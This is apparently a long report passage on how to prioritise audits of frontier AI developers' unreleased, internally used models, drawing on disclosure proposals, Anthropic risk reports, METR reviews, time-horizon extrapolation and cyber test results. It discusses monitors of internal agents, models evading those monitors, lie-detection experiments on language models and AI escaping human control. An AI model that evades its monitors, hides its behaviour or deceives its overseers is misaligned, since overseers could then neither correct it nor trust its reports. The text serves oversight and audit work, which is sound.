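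But neither list is complete. SaferAI scores only companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and then did so. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, which it chose from a public leaderboard, mainly for their deployed models. A selector who used only these ratings would miss Company D from the last section, which sells nothing, unless it published a framework or released a model.

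## What companies disclose about their unreleased systems

A company's safety framework describes what it intends to do with its models in general. An auditor deciding whether to examine a particular internal model needs to know what that model can do, what staff use it for, and who would notice if it misbehaved. Usually only the developer has this information, and it chooses how much to publish.

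### What an auditor would want to know first

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. The table shows the main questions and the drawbacks that the paper identifies in answering them.

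| Category | Main questions | What answering could cost the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from the public ones? What share of internal computing goes to them? | Competitors learn of a new model early and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | What tasks do the models do, and for how long without human steering? What share of changes to the training process does an expert review? | Competitors learn how the company works, and the public may object to so much autonomy |
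| Safety mitigations | What monitors the models, and has anyone tried to fool the monitors? | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade them |
| Governance | Who has access? Which uses does the company forbid? What does it do when a model misbehaves? | Weak rules embarrass the company |

Capabilities mostly determine how much harm a model could do. The other three categories better indicate the chance that a serious risk goes unaddressed. Suppose two developers have equally capable internal models, so no capability test would distinguish them. At one, the model works for minutes at a time and an expert reviews every change it makes to the training code. At the other, it works for days and experts review one change in ten. The second developer should be audited first.

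Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use it too. Stix and colleagues count only models that are exclusive to the developer. The wider definition is better for a selector's first request, because a released model can have permissions inside the company that no customer gives it. But exclusive models still need separate attention, since nobody outside the company has measured the capabilities a thief would gain by stealing one.

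If a developer will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would ask which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. They gave lower priority to asking how many internal deployments it has and how long each has been running. That seems the wrong order for choosing whom to audit, because without the number of deployments an auditor can't tell whether good answers about one model cover all of them.

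In June 2025, METR published its views on what outsiders need in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* Charnock and colleagues cite METR in support of disclosing who can use internal models and how staff can raise concerns. They also cite it for the drawback that a company that must publish what it finds may look less closely at its own practices. Economists describe the same effect in sellers who must disclose their test results.

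To address most of these drawbacks, Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties under a confidentiality agreement. The developer can also tell auditors about a new model immediately and the public after a short delay. This works once a developer has an auditor, but whoever chooses which developers to audit needs some of this information beforehand. A short confidential questionnaire, sent to every frontier developer whether or not it is later audited, would fill the gap, as long as whoever runs it has no competing product.

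### What companies publish now

System cards appear when a company announces a model, so they mostly describe internal use that has already happened. Charnock and colleagues report that in the documents accompanying Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model widely in the later stages of its development, and that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before opening it to wide internal use. The length of that test would be useful to an auditor, because a day is not long to test a model that is about to help build its successor, but the auditor would have learned it only after the period of risk had begun. Cards also tend to leave out uses that did not contribute to the released model, and a company that releases nothing need not publish a card.

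Under version 3 of its safety framework, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic has said that these reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones, but it will only "work towards" outside review.

The second edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It runs to 186 pages and includes a section on its coverage of unreleased models. Its analysis of misalignment deals mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Model 2 had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Model 3 followed in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Within about eleven weeks of publication,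 Anthropic had trained two models that the report could not have assessed. Charnock and colleagues would require an update every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. The second condition matters more at this pace, but it relies on the developer to judge which changes are significant.

Anthropic also reported faults that nobody outside had found. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. Because of the gap, Anthropic lowered its confidence about chemical and biological risks. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was impressed that the company had volunteered so much, assuming it had not silently left out the worst, which an outsider can't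 check from the report alone.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York requires similar summaries. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal deployments a developer must disclose, so two companies could both comply with summaries that differ greatly in usefulness. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models, but it is just as vague about how much detail to give.

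These summaries would still help a selector who could read them. California receives them from every large developer on the same schedule, so its officials can see when a company says more or less about its internal use, or stops mentioning a model. A private auditor can only ask the developer for a copy. That would be a reasonable first request, because the document already exists and the developer can't object to the work of preparing it. But a developer with no revenue, like Company D, falls below the law's size threshold and has no summary to share.

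### Two disclosures in November 2026

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed some information about how much their models speed up the companies' own research. No AI law required either disclosure, though a company that wants to sell shares must tell investors about material risks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, gives figures on the work its researchers hand to AI agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the main ones. In October, agents completed unaided an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, and the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000 worth each.

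OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This effect could be large. Suppose agents succeed at 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones. If easy tasks grew from 5 to 43 per cent of the total, overall success would double from 23 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large in seven months is unlikely, but an auditor would need data on the mix of tasks to rule it out.

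For someone choosing which developers to audit, the breakdown by task is more useful than the overall figure. OpenAI's agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs and 35 per cent of assignments to launch them. Stix and colleagues had no public evidence to draw on when they wrote about the permissions of internal systems in April 2025. OpenAI's figures show that its agents monitor training runs and start some of them. They don't show how many of the agents' changes a person reviews, or what happens to the 65 per cent of launches that an agent fails to complete alone. Some of these failures might only waste an afternoon, but others might leave a damaged model that someone goes on to use.

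The disclosure also reveals that an internal system exists. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred having the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An auditor could ask which model that was and look for it on the list OpenAI provides.

Anthropic's statement was shorter and had more direct consequences. Its safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed of the company's research progress. By then, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In a November 10 amendment to its US IPO filing, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

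An auditor can't check an expectation by testing today's models, and would need to see Anthropic's forecasts and the data behind them. But the statement gives a date for the threshold, so the auditor can ask whether the promised security and monitoring were in place on November 10. A statement in a share filing is unusually good evidence, because investors can sue if it is false. Few other frontier developers have had to make such statements.

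### METR's check of the February risk report

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows how much a check can change the reading of such a document. Anthropic had argued in February that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. The argument ran roughly as follows:

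1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. A model that can't do this job can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early warning sign for automation in other fields, such as biology.
4. Therefore the risk from automated research in any field is very low.

Anthropic's models scored too highly on most of its autonomy tests for them to support the first premise, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent.

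Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic then contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. However, Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

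The survey could not have supported a claim of very low risk even if all 16 answers had been clear. If every respondent had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher, all 16 would have ticked "Unlikely". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 per cent", or letting people write in a number.

METR also objected to how Anthropic conducted the survey. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey would help rule a higher danger level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. METR's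 earlier experiments had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

The second and third premises had problems too. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but Anthropic had offered no explicit argument for this. The danger can also arise without full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

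METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the published report. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found useful but not sufficient. METR was convinced by additional evidence from outside the company. It had tested the model itself, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research.

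An auditor assessing an unreleased model would not have months of public use as evidence. With only the same survey and private evidence, METR might have had to leave the question open or ask for much more evidence. So when a developer's written case for an internal model is about as strong as Anthropic's was in February, a selector should treat the risk as unresolved, even if METR accepted the conclusion for a released model.

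The review also lagged behind Anthropic's model development. METR began on March 6 and sent Anthropic its final versions on April 27. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report's claims nor METR's review covered.

METR has judged other documents more favorably. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found the evidence generally clearly presented. METR had seen five passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed both that review and the one in May, though it redacted nothing from either. Because METR's reviews can differ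 this much, anyone choosing which developers to audit should find out what the reviewers saw before giving a reviewed developer lower priority.

### The August report and the factor of two

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a longer private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

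METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

The August sentence may have been accurate as a best guess, but it was misleading because readers take "not yet" to mean that some distance remains, and the private version allowed for none. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such measurement. METR's estimate for October, from a separate assessment inside the company, was about 2, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. A selector who reads that a developer is below a threshold should therefore ask for the estimate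 and its range, and treat the developer as having crossed the threshold if the range includes it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in that assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Charnock and colleagues list the same danger among the drawbacks of disclosure. It is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a second auditor bound to secrecy.

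### What a published fault says about a developer

The public knows about the missing survey answer and the factor of 1.97 only because Anthropic let METR compare its public claims with private documents. Nobody has published such a comparison for xAI or DeepSeek, whose internal assessments, if they exist, could be better or much worse. Choosing which developers to audit by counting published faults would therefore now put Anthropic near the top of the list.

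Allowing an outside review can make a developer much more likely to have a fault published, even if its assessments are no more likely to contain errors than other developers' are. Suppose that every developer's assessment of its own models has a 0.5 chance of containing a serious error, and that a reviewer with access finds 80 per cent of such errors while outsiders without access find 5 per cent. The chance of a published fault is then 0.40 at a developer that allows a review and 0.025 at one that doesn't, a sixteenfold difference.

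A clean record is also stronger evidence when someone has reviewed the developer. If a review finds nothing, the chance of an error in the developer's assessment falls from 0.5 to 0.17. If nobody has reviewed the developer and no fault is public, the chance falls only to 0.49, so a selector should treat that developer almost exactly as if the selector knew nothing about the assessment.

The faults in Anthropic's reports still matter, because in both reports the published wording made the risk look lower than the underlying evidence did. Two cases are not many, but a company has an interest in understating its risks, so a selector would be right to discount Anthropic's future reports somewhat. Every developer has the same interest, so the discount should apply to all their reports, including those nobody has checked. When a reviewer finds a fault and the company corrects it, this should also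 lower the chance of an unaddressed risk, which is what matters for the ranking.

### How to check that the list is complete

Each of these reviews concerned models that Anthropic had chosen to describe, so none could have shown that there were no others. The table compares four ways of looking for an undisclosed model.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss | What auditors have tried |
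|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | Conflicts between the list and other documents | A model the company deliberately leaves off every document | Anthropic gave METR code names and dates for several unreleased models |
| Records of computing use | A large training run that no listed model explains | Small modifications of a listed model | METR saw such records at Anthropic, but to measure the pace of progress |
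| Signed statements | Little directly, though they make a false answer costlier | A lie that the company expects nobody to discover | OpenAI answered a written checklist from METR about GPT-5 |
| Staff interviews | Models in daily use that are not on the list | Projects that few people know about | METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic, on agreed subjects |

An inventory of models comes first, because the other checks need something to compare with. Charnock and colleagues expect compiling one and reconciling it with other records to be among the main costs of starting to report, which suggests that developers may not already have a usable list. A good entry would give the model's parent, the date its training ended, the dates when the first employees and then most employees could use it, its permissions and its latest tests. Brinsa notes that METR found the date of access for most employees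 especially useful, because it places a model that was never released on the same timeline as released ones.

A company may disclose unreleased models under names it doesn't use internally. METR learned of Models 2, 3 and 4 and of an unreleased model from 2022, but it understood that Anthropic used different code names for them internally. An auditor who knows a system only as "Model 3" can't recognise it in a log of computing jobs or in a researcher's messages, or tell whether an unfamiliar name there belongs to a model the company hasn't disclosed. Auditors need a list that matches the disclosed names to the internal ones, even if only one person on the team is allowed to hold it.

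Computing records are harder to falsify than a list, because the chips exist and someone pays for their electricity. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and accounts for them like this:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training of listed models | 50 |
| Internal use by staff and agents | 40 |
| Experiments | 110 |
| Idle or under repair | 12 |
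| Unexplained | 4 |

At the speeds assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. That is too large to fit into the unexplained remainder, but it could easily go unnoticed among the experiments. The auditor should therefore ask for the largest individual jobs in that category, where a run of this size would stand out unless the developer had split it up. The auditor would still miss the removal of a listed model's safeguards, which might take only 0.03 per cent of the quarter's chip-hours.

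METR had much of the data needed for such a comparison at Anthropic. Its list of the data it saw, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes computing power for training in many areas, spending on AI agents over time and headcount. But METR was measuring how fast research was moving, and it did not report reconciling these records with a full list of models. Of the checks that nobody is known to have carried out, this one therefore remains the most promising.

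Signed statements take almost no money or effort to produce. In 2025, OpenAI answered what METR called an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. The checklist covered one model that was about to be released, but an auditor could use the same format for a whole company. A senior executive would sign a statement that the attached list includes every model above a given level of ability that staff or agents have used since a given date.

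Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because a written record can be used against them later. This is plausible for a model that will eventually be released, since users would discover what it can do, but less so for one that a company uses for a year, keeps secret and then deletes. Signing a report helps most when the auditor can also check a sample of the records behind it and when false statements carry a legal penalty.

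Interviews can reveal what documents leave out, but only if the auditor talks to someone who knows about it. If 5 per cent of staff know about a model missing from the company's list, 15 interviews with randomly chosen employees have a 54 per cent chance of including someone who does. If 1 per cent know, the chance is 14 per cent. METR spoke to key staff, who probably know more than most, but the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, which would include a secret model. An auditor could improve the odds by asking every interviewee the same harmless question, such as which model they had used most that week, and comparing the answers with the list.

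## Tests of models, and how far they reach unreleased ones

Tests can show some of what a developer's models can do, which even a complete list of those models does not. How much tests reveal about an unreleased model depends on when they take place and whether the developer helps.

### With and without the developer's help

Anyone can test a released model without the developer's help. A developer can also let outsiders test a model shortly before its release, or one that it uses only internally. The table shows what each kind of test offers someone deciding whom to audit.

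| Test | What it shows | What it misses | Which developers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, without the company's help | The least that the developer can build | Newer models, and abilities that safeguards block | All that release a model |
| Model shortly before release | What the next product can do, sometimes with its safeguards off | Models that the developer won't release, and the weeks when staff already used this one | Those that cooperate |
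| Internal model | What a system in use inside the company can do now | Models that the developer hasn't mentioned | The few that agree |

Results from different developers are hard to compare. Of the 15 model evaluation reports listed on its website, METR produced 12 in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and METR wrote them without any company's involvement. For its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to a version of the model without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. It had nothing like that from DeepSeek, so a finding of low risk for DeepSeek's models would deserve less confidence.

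A missing score from METR means very little, because METR publishes a time horizon, its main measure of ability, only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no result, partly because METR has limited capacity. An evaluator may also know a result before the public does. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, when the model was still internal, and added the result to its public page on May 8.

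Tests of released models are still the best starting point for choosing which developers to audit, because they need no permission and apply the same standard to every developer. But they can't assess a developer that releases no models, and other developers may already have more capable models than the ones tested.

### From a public model to an internal one

A selector who can't test an internal model can estimate its ability from that of the developer's public models, and METR's time horizon is a convenient measure for this. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon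 succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent takes.

The horizon of the best models has grown exponentially. If it doubles every D days, and an internal model is L days ahead of the public one, the internal model's horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L ÷ D)

D depends on the period. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimates after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The table applies the revised estimates to two possible leads.

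| Period | Doubling time | Factor for a 90-day lead | Factor for a 180-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.0 | 4.1 |

METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so a 90-day lead corresponds to a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The doubling time has been fairly stable. In a chart by Dror Poleg that uses METR's results up to April 2026, it is about 129 days for the period since 2023.

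METR fits its trend to release dates, so L should run from the public model's release to the date when the developer would be ready to release the internal one. If the public model came out 60 days ago and the internal one is 90 days from release, L is 150 days and the factor is 2.2. People usually think of a lead as starting today, which would wrongly make L 90 days and the factor 1.6.

Mythos Preview provides a rough check of the formula. Anthropic announced the model about two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. With L = 60 and D = 131, the formula gives Mythos Preview a time horizon of 12 × 1.37, or about 16.5 hours. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted about 16 hours from the model's benchmark scores, before METR published a result. METR later estimated at least 16 hours, with a wide margin of error.

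The agreement is weak evidence, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If the true horizon had been 40 hours, METR might still have reported "at least 16". A selector could apply the formula again to a hypothetical Anthropic model 90 days ahead of Mythos Preview. Its horizon would be at least 26 hours if horizons double every 131 days, or at least 32 hours if they double every 89 days, but METR's tasks couldn't confirm either number.

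For choosing between developers, the lead matters more than the doubling time. With D = 131, if every developer's internal models are 90 days ahead, the formula multiplies every score by 1.6 and leaves the order unchanged. But leads can differ. If one developer has a public model with a 12-hour horizon and releases models 30 days after finishing them, and another has a public model with an 8-hour horizon but waits 150 days, the estimates for their internal models are 14 and 18 hours, which puts the second developer ahead. The selector therefore needs each developer's lead, and only the developer can say when it finished its models.

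The doubling time may also shrink as AI speeds up AI research. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast by October 2026. If that halved the 89-day doubling time, a 90-day lead would mean a factor of about 4. This is a guess about one company, but extrapolating from old public data is likely to give too low an estimate for the developers whose internal models help most with research.

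### When the trend breaks

The formula assumes smooth progress. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

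Epoch AI's index isn't measured in hours, so its result can't be used directly in METR's formula. But a jump of the same size in the time horizon would add seven months to L. For a model with a 90-day lead, the factor would rise from 1.6 to 5, with a range of 2.6 to 13 across Epoch AI's interval. Uncertainty about a jump therefore matters much more than uncertainty about the doubling time.

The name "Mythos Preview" also covered two different models. Some benchmark results came from an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5 in these skills, and others came from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Epoch AI attributes part of the public argument about the model to this confusion. METR's time horizon is also for an early version. Someone choosing which developers to audit from the early results would have rated Anthropic and OpenAI roughly equal on exploits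 just as Anthropic was pulling ahead. Test results for an internal model should therefore always be reported with the exact version and its date, and they quickly become less useful if training continues.

Epoch AI could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for the search, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better than earlier tools. So a selector who learns that a model has made a jump in one skill shouldn't assume the same jump in others.

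Later in the year, GPT-6.2 Astra solved a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had predicted no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. A model had to obtain a password code that would give it control of the research department's systems. The table gives the results, taken from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

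| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about three months after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to the formula's 90-day case. A factor of 1.6 would not lead anyone to expect a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The news site gentic.news reports that by February AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber skills from 8 months to 4.7. Over 90 days, that raises the factor only from 1.3 to 1.5.

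Sudden leaps in a final score can come partly from steady improvement at each step. An attack on a network consists of many steps, and one failure can end it. If there are 20 steps, a model that completes each with a probability of 0.80 succeeds in about 1 per cent of attempts, while a model with a probability of 0.99 succeeds in 82 per cent. Partial scores, such as the number of steps completed, are therefore more useful than passes and failures for choosing which developers to audit. A developer whose public model fails a test at the last step may well have an internal model that passes it.

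Help Net Security lists several reasons for caution about AISI's result. OpenAI's safeguards and one of Windows' main protections were off, and there were no human defenders. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. These conditions make the test a poor guide to what a stranger could do with the public version, but some of them fit internal use quite well. Companies keep versions without safeguards for research, and an AI agent that works for a developer already starts inside its network. A real developer would hopefully have staff watching, though, and would probably depend more on cloud services than AISI's imaginary company did.

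Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, also measured a sharp rise, and GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws. But the model didn't succeed against fully hardened targets, and it scored 52 per cent for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. The evasion score is the relevant one for a selector worried about an internal agent that hides from its monitors.

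In August, OpenAI publicly warned of a potential shift in the cyber abilities of an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. AISI's result supports OpenAI's later decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. OpenAI's warning was therefore a better guide to the unreleased model than any trend in public scores.

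### Asking developers what they expect

METR had already tried to use a developer's private knowledge in this way. In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and wanted to know whether anything OpenAI might build over the next six months could pose a catastrophic risk. Its estimate went roughly as follows:

1. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
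2. It calculated a range of plausible growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models.
3. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release.
4. It combined these uncertainties and took a value that only 2.5 per cent of the projections exceeded.
5. This gave a pessimistic estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

The simple formula gives about 8 hours with L = 200 and D = 131. The difference is METR's allowance for measurement error and faster growth, and a selector who wants to avoid missing a dangerous model should make a similar allowance. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours, which it considered too low for AI to automate research or survive on its own outside human control.

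The weak point was that the trend might have broken, which past data cannot rule out. OpenAI helped address this by telling METR that the model's abilities matched what OpenAI expected from the increase in computing power, and that it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. It also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR had chosen 60 days before OpenAI told it anything, and later wrote that the private information made it more confident in the limit.

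METR did not verify any of these statements. Putting them in writing made lying riskier for OpenAI, but even an honest answer can be wrong, because a developer can be surprised by its own model.

The projection also applied only to OpenAI. In March 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was already above 13 hours 25 minutes. Someone choosing which developers to audit would have been wrong within four months if they had applied OpenAI's limit to the whole industry, even though METR's projection for OpenAI may have been sound.

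Twice a year, a selector could ask every frontier developer whether it expects any model in the next six months, including those it doesn't plan to release, to exceed the trend on a few named tests. If so, the selector would ask by how much and when staff will begin to use the model. The answers would supply L, and a warning of a jump would justify an early visit. The selector could also keep a record of each developer's forecasts and, if they had been too low three times in a row, add a margin to the fourth or stop relying on them.

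### How much access a test needs

The result of a test also depends on what the developer allows the tester to do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal calculations and train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can inspect and change any part of the model.

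Deeper access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability. For example, testers who can train a model further can find out whether it could answer questions about weapons that it normally refuses. Deeper access also makes leaks more damaging, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of that risk with measures such as letting testers work on site or through a restricted connection.

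Their paper combines access to the model with information about it into three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information a significant jump in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information a step change. This makes sense when a model's abilities are roughly known, but a tester can't tell whether an unreleased model is a minor update or a step change until after the test. A developer that describes its internal model as a small improvement would qualify for the shallowest test, the one least likely to prove it wrong. It is safer to start at the middle level unless independent evidence supports the developer's description.

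Outside testers often lack time as well as access. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Evaluators can have very little time to test a model, as METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received an early version on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI confirmed that the second was final. The next day it told METR that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. A full time-horizon measurement normally takes at least one to two weeks, so METR had to do much of this work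 in a fraction of the usual time.

A developer that plans to keep a model internal has no launch date to meet, so it has less excuse for a short test. But its staff may be using the model during the test, in which case a longer test also means longer exposure to the model's risks before the results are known. The developer could avoid this by delaying wide internal use until the test is over. If it won't, a short first test followed by a longer one is probably better than a single four-week test.

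### Three experiments on access, data and computing power

Few studies have measured how much deeper access helps. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three audits under fully controlled conditions. In each, they trained a small neural network, the detector, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the detector could access, how many of the model's answers it received, and the detector's size. They ran each combination 64 times.

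The first audit estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small two-class classifiers for it, with different degrees of bias. The second used 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether a detector could spot the queries that a dishonest developer had answered with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The third tried to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

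For substitutions and lies, the score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Audit | Effect of seeing inside the model | Effect of more answers | Effect of a larger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the detector is fairly large | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
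| Substituted answers | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest detectors |
| Lies | The first internal layer adds 0.13, further ones 0.01 or less each | Adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035, given plenty of answers |

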